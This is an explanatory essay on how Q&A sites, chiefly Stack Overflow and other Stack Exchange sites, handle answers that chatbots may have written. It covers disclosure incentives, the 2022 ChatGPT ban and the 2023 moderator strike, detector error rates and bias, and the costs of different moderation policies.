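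A truthful label on a chatbot answer means readers don't have to guess where it came from. Labeling also protects people who write their own answers from suspicion, at least if readers believe that other posters label their chatbot answers. A label can also remind readers to make the right checks, such as whether a command exists.

The main objection is that disclosure punishes honesty. In the thirteen experiments on disclosure, people and organisations that admitted using AI lost trust because their work seemed less legitimate. Another study in the *LLM or Human?* summary found that an AI label left trust in the text unchanged, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. On a site where people answer partly to build a reputation, that is a strong reason to keep quiet. A poster who cares only about how readers see her gains from disclosing if

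D < q × C

where D is the trust she loses by disclosing, q the chance that someone exposes her if she doesn't, and C the trust she would lose then. If exposure is unlikely, say 20%, it has to cost her more than five times as much as disclosure. Readers who rarely recognise chatbot text can't supply that threat.

People seem to rarely volunteer that they used AI when saying so could hurt them. Dibia cites research by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran a detector on 14,419 self-published novels. Books with substantial amounts of detected AI text had reached the top sales ranks, and none of them carried a disclosure.

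Partial disclosure can also lead readers to give unlabelled answers too much credit. Suppose that chatbots wrote 300 of 1,000 answers and that posters label 100 of those. Readers who assume that a person wrote every unlabelled answer will be wrong about 200 of the remaining 900 (22%). Careful posters are probably more willing to disclose, so the unlabelled chatbot answers may also be worse than the labelled ones. The short-story experiment shows how large the undeserved credit could be, though its participants had read an explicit false statement, which is probably more persuasive than a missing label.

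More specific labels might reduce the penalty. "AI-generated" covers both a pasted reply that nobody has read and an expert's answer with AI-corrected English. The readers of the abstracts treated those two cases differently when they knew which was which. But they disagreed about whether writers should have to disclose AI help. About 39% strongly favoured disclosure, while another 35% were enthusiastic about language models but tended to reject a duty to disclose help with writing. On a technical site, a poster could also say what she has tested and on which version of the software. That information is more useful to someone deciding whether to run a command than knowing who worded the answer.

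### Judging the content and ignoring the source

Some people argue that readers should examine an answer and ignore who wrote it, because whether a command works doesn't depend on its author. This would spare honest writers from suspicion and stop readers from rejecting good chatbot answers.

It is good advice when checking is cheap. Suppose that on some subject 20% of chatbot answers and 10% of human answers are wrong. These rates are invented, and with a current model the order might be reversed. A reader runs a test that correct answers always pass:

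| Errors the test catches | Chatbot answers that pass but are wrong | Human-written answers that pass but are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 19% | 10% |

With the good test, both kinds of answer are safe enough for most purposes, so the source hardly matters. With the poor test, which is all that many security settings allow, the source is still one of the few clues the reader has, and ignoring it means treating a 19% risk the same as a 10% risk.

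This defence of judging an answer by its source works for a truthful label, but much less well for a suspicion. Suppose again that chatbots wrote 10% of the answers and that a reader judges the source correctly 73% of the time. Most of the answers she suspects are still human-written, so with the same error rates, about 12% of them are wrong, compared with about 10% of those she doesn't suspect. Her suspicion barely changes the odds that an answer is wrong, and if the answer is about a firewall, she would do better to spend the time reading the manual.

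## How Q&A sites moderate answers whose source is uncertain

A moderator who wrongly suspects that a chatbot wrote an answer may delete it and suspend the person who wrote it, whereas a reader with the same suspicion can move on to the next answer. Stack Overflow's moderators have had to decide whether to remove suspected chatbot answers since December 2022, and in 2023 they went on strike over how much evidence they needed.

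### The ban of December 2022

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers within days of the chatbot's release. They announced that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low" (quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*). Users had already posted thousands of these answers, according to The Decoder. The ban was meant to be temporary and covered everything on the site except the "about me" texts in users' profiles.

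The answers looked plausible, so someone who knew the subject had to read each one closely to find the errors. If pasting an answer takes one minute and checking it takes ten, one person pasting steadily can keep ten experts busy. The experts have to check the correct answers too, so the moderators' argument didn't depend on every chatbot answer being bad.

The ban reached a net score of 5,249 votes, which Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, describe as the highest ever on the network's meta forum. The company also supported the ban. It let moderators suspend people for 30 days on a first offence and made new users wait 30 minutes between posts instead of three.

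### The company changes its mind

On 29 May 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop using detectors and, in general, to stop suspending people for posting AI text. It published the full instructions on Meta Stack Exchange two months later. Staff had tested detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, so every flag was a false positive. The detectors flagged 32% of the posts, give or take 6 percentage points.

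Combining two detectors didn't solve the problem. The error rate rose to about 50% if a flag from either one counted, and was still about 12% if both had to agree. The 12% is roughly what we would expect if the detectors made their mistakes independently, since 32% of 32% is about 10%.

The company then misread its own 50% figure, writing that half of the flags from either detector could be wrong. The figure is the share of human-written posts that get flagged. If chatbots wrote 2.5% of the answers, the company's later estimate for early 2023, about 95% of the flags would be false even if the detectors caught every chatbot answer.

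Staff also compared suspensions with participation by country. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for using ChatGPT as their activity would predict, those in Bangladesh 2.7 times, those in India 1.75 times and those in the United States only 0.6 times. The company blamed the detectors' bias against English written by non-native speakers, but one commenter replied that people in some countries may use ChatGPT more. The ratios fit either explanation, because nobody knew which suspensions were correct.

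From then on, the company would accept only a voluntary admission by the author as evidence that an answer came from a chatbot. It counted obvious leftover chatbot text as an admission, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cut-off date or advice to try "a forum like Stack Overflow". Moderators could still suspend someone for posting a flood of poor answers if they gave poor quality as the reason. The ban officially remained, but moderators could rarely enforce it.

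One moderator objected that Stack Overflow's volunteers had realised within about two weeks that the detectors were unreliable, and had never used them as their main evidence. If so, the 32% figure is weak evidence of how often moderators themselves were wrong. The company argued that people had learned what AI text "sounds" like partly from faulty detectors, so their instincts might be faulty too.

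### The strike and the disputed suspensions

On 5 June 2023, moderators and other users published an open letter announcing a strike. They accused the company of banning nearly all moderation of AI text, overriding the communities' own rules, and giving moderators stricter instructions in private than it had described in public. By 9 June, more than 1,100 people had signed, including over 100 of the network's 538 elected or appointed moderators, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). A moderator on strike told IT Brew that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more. Scholtz and colleagues also found a dip in the number of questions users closed.

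Two days into the strike, the company published some of the data behind its decision. Stack Exchange saves a draft a few seconds after a user stops typing, so someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves few drafts. People who write in another program also leave few, so drafts can't show which answers came from a chatbot. But changes in the overall pattern give a rough estimate of how many did. By this estimate, users posted about 700 chatbot answers a week in early 2023, but only 70 to 100 a week by June.

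Suspensions had not fallen to match. Before the new penalties, about 0.4% of users who posted at least three answers in a given week were suspended within three weeks, compared with 6.6% afterwards. The company calculated that if each suspended user had posted three chatbot answers, there should have been at least 330 such answers a week. It concluded that many of the suspensions were probably mistakes.

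One weakness of the calculation is that it can count suspended users in weeks when they posted no chatbot answers. Suppose a user posts several answers of her own in each of three weeks, then pastes one chatbot answer and is suspended. She counts towards the suspension rate in all three weeks because of that one answer. If every suspended user were like her, the company's figure of 330 would fall to about 37, below its own estimate of 70 to 100. The draft measure could also miss people who edited the chatbot's text on the site.

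The company also had evidence from appeals. Staff who reviewed appeals against these suspensions often couldn't confirm that the moderator was right, which they said almost never happened with other kinds of suspension. That is a good reason to worry about the process, but an unconfirmed accusation can still be true, and the company conceded that the proportion of mistakes might be small.

### The settlement and the current rule

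The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August 2023, and the strike ended five days later. Moderators could again remove answers as chatbot-written if they found either one strong sign, meaning one that almost never occurs in human writing, or several weak ones. Moderators would normally warn users first and suspend them only for repeated offences. The company also promised to show a notice about the ban to people who paste text into the answer box, because many suspended users hadn't known about the ban.

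Staff, moderators and experienced users would draw up and test the list of signs of chatbot writing together. The company was willing to publish the list, but the moderators' representatives asked it not to, because posters could use it to avoid detection. In the interim policy on Meta Stack Exchange, the company apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. It no longer required moderators to provide evidence with every removal, but they had to be able to explain a decision if staff asked.

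Secrecy hurts users who are falsely accused, because they can't easily defend an answer without knowing what made it look suspicious. Staff can check the moderator's reasoning for them, but neither side can look up who wrote the text. The agreement also provided for a test of how well moderators recognise AI text, which would supply evidence the dispute lacks.

The ban still applied when Ma and colleagues described it in February 2026. An article quoted in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* explains that the ban covers rewording as well as writing. An expert who asks a chatbot to tidy her English therefore breaks the same rule as someone who pastes in an answer he doesn't understand. This makes the rule simple to state but even harder for moderators to enforce consistently, because light editing may leave no visible trace.

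### AI answers from the company itself

The company has also built its own tools for generating answers. DevClass's *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes the Answer Assistant, an experiment on the network's sites about arts and crafts, user experience and the Raspberry Pi, a small computer. The software drafts an answer that stays hidden until users with at least 50 reputation points have checked it. The site then publishes it under a bot's name. The company said it wanted fewer unanswered questions and more participation, but most early responses to the experiment were negative.

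Users have accused the company of inconsistency. One wrote in 2023 that the company was rejecting detectors as unreliable while allowing equally unreliable chatbots to write answers. This criticism intensified in May 2024, when the company agreed to supply Stack Overflow's content to OpenAI. Some contributors deleted or defaced their own answers in protest, and the site suspended users for doing so.

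The company has replied that AI should add to human expertise, not replace it. Unlike with a pasted answer, readers can see that a bot wrote the Answer Assistant's answer and that somebody has reviewed it. But reviewers need a score of only 50, and their approval doesn't guarantee that the answer works. The experiment is also hard to reconcile with one of Stack Overflow's arguments for the ban. According to DevClass, Stack Overflow says on its help page that anyone who wanted an AI answer may already have asked for one elsewhere. That argument applies equally to answers from the company's bot.

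Scholtz and colleagues analysed 81 posts by established users responding to four of the company's AI announcements. Of the posts about credit for contributors' work, 98% were negative. People who dislike an announcement are more likely to reply to it, so this figure does not estimate what all contributors think. The complaints also went beyond moderation, as many of these users felt that the company was selling work they had done without pay.

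### Evidence other than style

Moderators can look at how an account behaves, including the draft records and posting speed, as well as how its answers read. Someone who posts three long answers about unrelated programming languages within ten minutes probably didn't write them in that time. They could have prepared the answers earlier or copied them from their own notes, so speed is a reason to look more closely. The company's May 2023 instructions allowed moderators to use timing only in this way.

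Readers can compare an answer with the account's earlier posts. A person who has posted short, misspelled replies for years and suddenly writes polished essays has probably changed how she works, though she may have started using a chatbot only to correct her English. In the comments recorded in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), one user describes starting with a suspicious post and then relying heavily on the author's history. This doesn't help with new accounts, which have no history.

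Invented references are useful because a moderator can check them without much technical knowledge. If an answer cites a documentation page that never existed, the moderator can be confident that the answer is defective. The citation is also some evidence that a chatbot wrote the answer, though people misremember titles and websites delete pages. Code that fails is weaker evidence of a chatbot, because people often post broken code, and is more useful for showing that the answer needs correcting.

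A few signs are almost conclusive, such as an answer that begins by calling its author a large language model, but they catch only careless posters. For other answers, moderators have to combine weaker signs. Suppose that chatbots write 2.5% of answers and that each weak sign is four times as common in their answers as in human ones. If an answer shows two independent signs, the chance that a chatbot wrote it is 29%. A third sign raises the chance to 62%, or less if the signs overlap. Even 62% is far too low to justify a suspension.

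### What detectors measure

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the words in a text are, according to a language model's predictions. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so their text often has low perplexity. GPTZero, one of the best-known detectors, combined perplexity with a measure of how much sentence length varies. Other detectors are language models trained on labelled examples of human and AI text.

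People can also write predictable sentences, especially in a second language. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of them, and all seven flagged 18. (A review cited earlier attributed these 89 flags, nearly 98%, to a single detector, apparently by mistake.)

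When Liang's team then asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, so the detectors flagged the students' own writing more often than the versions ChatGPT had changed. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions exam and reported almost perfect accuracy, with no disadvantage for non-native writers. A detector can therefore be fair and accurate on the kind of text it was trained for, but its performance on other kinds of text has to be checked.

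Those 2023 results are out of date. In the 2026 web survey by Bestvater and colleagues, the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT as AI-written. That is far better, but web pages are usually longer than forum answers and contain less code.

A stricter threshold also reduces false accusations. In June 2023, Stack Exchange tested a detector from the AI company Hugging Face on 500 older answers of at least 400 characters. The detector scores each text from 0 to 1.

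| Score needed for a flag | Human-written answers flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 1 in 5.5 |
| 0.90 | about 1 in 13 |
| 0.97 | about 1 in 20 |
| 0.9975 | about 1 in 50 |

The company wanted an error rate below 1 in 50 before it would consider using a detector. It could reach that rate only with an extreme threshold, where its estimate of the error rate is based on about ten flagged answers. It did not report how many chatbot answers the detector would still catch at that threshold.

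### Comparing an answer with a chatbot's

SOGPTSpotter, the detector that Ma and colleagues published in February 2026, uses the question to help check the answer, whereas an essay detector usually has no question to work with. It uses a chatbot to generate a reference answer to the question, measures how closely the suspicious answer resembles it, and flags any answer above a set level of similarity.

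The team trained the software on sets of three texts: a reference answer R, another chatbot answer C and a human-written answer H. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the distance D between two lists is one minus their cosine similarity. During training, the software tries to reduce

loss = max(0, D(R, C) − D(R, H) + 0.6)

The loss is zero once the human-written answer is at least 0.6 further from the reference than the chatbot answer. The network therefore learns to place chatbot answers near the reference and human ones far away, whatever the question is about.

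The researchers collected 6,000 questions with human answers from before ChatGPT and used 600 of them for the final test. They compared several detectors on the same answers. These counts follow from the percentages they report:

| Detector | Chatbot answers caught, out of 600 | Human answers wrongly flagged, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 491 | 133 |
| GPTZero | 450 | 87 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the same data | 585 | 35 |
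| SOGPTSpotter | 580 | 8 |

SOGPTSpotter classified 97.67% of answers correctly. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that the team had trained for the task, caught slightly more chatbot answers but wrongly flagged over four times as many human-written ones. GPTZero and DetectGPT had no special training on Stack Overflow, which probably explains much of why they did worse.

The eight false accusations come from an unusually favourable sample. Every human answer had been accepted, had more than five upvotes, and was written by a user with over 1,000 reputation points. New users who write hesitant English may be at greater risk of false accusation, and they are also the people moderators are most likely to suspect.

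Short answers were harder for every detector. One difficult case the researchers cite is a ChatGPT answer of two plain sentences about setting a response in a web framework, with nothing to suggest that a machine wrote it. Detectors could also mistake human answers for ChatGPT's when they consisted mostly of code. SOGPTSpotter still did better than the others on short texts, presumably because the reference answer gives it additional information.

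The results were also worse for other chatbots. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of chatbot answers caught, was 97.6% for ChatGPT but 93.0% for Llama 3, 92.5% for Gemini and 91.2% for Claude 3. These figures may be too high for ordinary use, because the researchers generated the reference answers with the same model that had written the suspicious ones, and a moderator usually doesn't know which model to choose. All these models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't test answers that a person had partly rewritten.

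### The 47 deleted answers

Ma and colleagues also ran the software on 50,000 random answers posted on the live site between November 2022 and April 2024, and it flagged 146. They picked 50 of these, replaced the text of each with a note that the content was AI-generated and might be misleading, and submitted the changes for review. Reviewers approved 47, and the site deleted those answers. Of the three they rejected, two were under 30 tokens long and one was mostly code.

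The researchers treat the 94% approval rate as evidence that the detector works. It shows that reviewers found the accusations believable, but they saw each accusation before deciding. Nobody asked the 47 posters how they wrote their answers, and there was no independent record of who wrote them. A reviewer might also have approved a deletion because the answer was poor. A better test would have included some answers written before ChatGPT, with the same accusation attached. If reviewers had approved many of those deletions too, we would know that the accusation was persuading them.

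The number of flags is also surprisingly low. In the laboratory, the software wrongly flagged 8 of 600 human answers, or 1.3%. At that rate, it should have wrongly flagged over 600 of the 50,000 mostly human answers in the trial, but it flagged only 146 in total. It must have behaved differently on ordinary answers. Perhaps many were short, and the software tends to classify short answers as human. That would reduce false flags, but it would also cause the software to miss more chatbot answers. The researchers didn't check the answers it didn't flag, so the number of chatbot answers it missed is unknown.

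### What bans do to a community

Several Stack Exchange sites banned AI text after ChatGPT's release, while others didn't. Yuanhong Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, used this difference to estimate what the bans did. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change on sites with a ban to the change on sites without one:

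effect = (after − before, with a ban) − (after − before, without a ban)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as ChatGPT's general popularity. Bans led people to ask more questions, but a smaller share of questions received a satisfactory answer in the expected time. Both effects appeared only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the study gives no reason to think that Stack Overflow's ban brought in questions or slowed answers.

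The success rate may fall after a ban partly because people ask more questions. Suppose a site answers 70 of 100 questions well before a ban and 75 of 120 afterward. Its success rate falls from 70% to about 63%, although more people get help. The researchers also think that bans removed useful chatbot answers, because answers slowed down where chatbots are reliable and readers care little about social contact. Questions increased mainly where chatbots are less reliable and readers care more about social contact. People also wrote more detailed and sociable posts after a ban, which may be worth a longer wait.

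The method assumes that the two groups of sites would have changed in the same way without the bans. Communities chose their own rules, so the assumption is uncertain. A site with many committed volunteers may be more likely both to ban AI text and to attract questions.

*Unraveling the Impact* uses the same method to compare Stack Overflow with the discussion site Reddit, and finds that people wrote their Stack Overflow answers differently after the ban. Because the ban came only days after ChatGPT's release, the comparison is valid only if ChatGPT itself changed writing on both sites in much the same way.

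### Why experienced contributors leave

Even with a ban, a site needs people who can write good answers. On Stack Overflow, users who posted at least three answers a week had been writing about half of all answers. The number of these users fell by 42% in roughly the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Stack Exchange had found a slow decline since late 2016, but the rate of loss quadrupled in this period.

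Kenny Ching's study of 24,304 contributors is also about high-reputation users leaving. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports the view that AI pushed experts off the platform whose answers had helped train it. That is plausible, but AI could have done so in several ways, and some experts may have left for other reasons.

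The company suspected that moderators were driving people away. It estimated that suspensions alone would reduce the number of frequent answerers by about 2.2% a week, close to the 2.4% decline it observed. But the estimate assumes that suspensions fell evenly on new and established users, which makes the match less convincing. If most of the suspensions were correct, part of the decline also came from removing people who had never written their own answers, which is not a loss of expertise.

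A shortage of questions is another possible cause. The company rejected this explanation in 2023 because there were about 18 new questions a week for every frequent answerer, more than before. But that count doesn't show how many questions were worth answering. If people took the easy ones to ChatGPT, the rest may have been harder or more obscure, and each volunteer might have answered fewer of them. By 2026, with fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, a shortage is much more likely to matter.

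Contributors may also have left because of the company's decisions. Scholtz and colleagues link the fall in participation to anger about the strike, the sale of data and the lack of credit, but say they can't establish a cause. Weekly totals can't establish one either, because the number of frequent answerers will fall if old ones leave, but also if nobody new replaces them. To distinguish the two, researchers have to follow individuals over time, and ideally ask those who left why.

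### Different rules on other sites

The network's other sites don't all follow Stack Overflow. Server Fault, a site for people who run computer systems, allows users to include AI text if they say which service wrote it and what they asked. They should quote only what they need to support their own answer, as they would with any other source. MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, is stricter. Under its policy, *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will probably delete a post if they think AI generated its mathematical content, and the author loses any reputation points earned from it. Because this rule applies to the mathematics, someone who only had her English corrected is less likely to be penalized than on Stack Overflow.

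EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, labels posts that its moderators consider AI-written. The moderators describe this as a compromise between banning such text and leaving it alone. Authors can dispute the label. A wrong label does less damage than a wrongful deletion because people can still read the post.

Reddit's moderators are also volunteers and face the same problem on a much wider range of subjects. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman point out that researchers who use simple signs to find AI posts find only a small portion of them. A moderator who finds ten such posts doesn't know whether she has missed two or two hundred, so she can't judge from her removals whether a rule is working.

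### Four policies and what they cost

A site can ban chatbot answers, require disclosure, judge answers only by their quality, or limit how fast people post. It can also combine these, as Stack Overflow did when it limited how fast new users could post during its ban.

| Policy | What moderators have to establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by source | That a chatbot wrote the answer | False accusations, and the loss of good chatbot answers |
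| Disclosure | That a poster hid the use of a chatbot | Honest posters lose trust while others stay silent |
| Quality only | That the answer is wrong or unhelpful | Experts' time |
| Posting limits | How many answers an account has posted | Delays for fast human writers |

A ban on chatbot answers lets moderators remove large numbers of similar answers without checking the technical content of each one, which was its main advantage in December 2022. It works best against careless people who post in bulk, since they leave the clearest traces. People who post one edited answer a week are the hardest to catch, but they also do the least harm to the site's volunteers.

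A rule that chatbot answers must be labeled is easier for posters to follow than a ban, and it keeps useful answers on the page. Moderators still have to judge the source when they suspect that someone has left out the label, and they have no better evidence than they would under a ban. But they can respond more gently, by asking the author or adding a label themselves.

Judging answers only on quality avoids accusations about authorship and treats wrong answers the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. But it takes a lot of work. Stack Overflow received about 28,000 answers a week in early 2023, based on the company's estimate that 700 chatbot answers made up 2.5% of the total. Checking them all at ten minutes each would have taken more than 4,600 hours a week. Voting can replace some of this checking, but critics of the company's 2023 instructions pointed out that convincing wrong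 answers also get upvotes. Now that the site receives so few new questions, checking every answer is more realistic, provided that enough experts remain to do it.

A site can limit how often an account posts without judging the source or quality of its answers. Raising the wait between posts from three minutes to 30 cuts the most an account can publish from 20 answers an hour to two. If checking an answer takes ten minutes, one expert can keep up with three accounts under the longer wait, while the shorter wait would require more than three experts for each account. The longer wait also slows down a newcomer who knows the answers to five questions, and a determined poster can get around it by opening more accounts. But waiting half an hour harms a newcomer much less than having a moderator delete their own work as a chatbot's.
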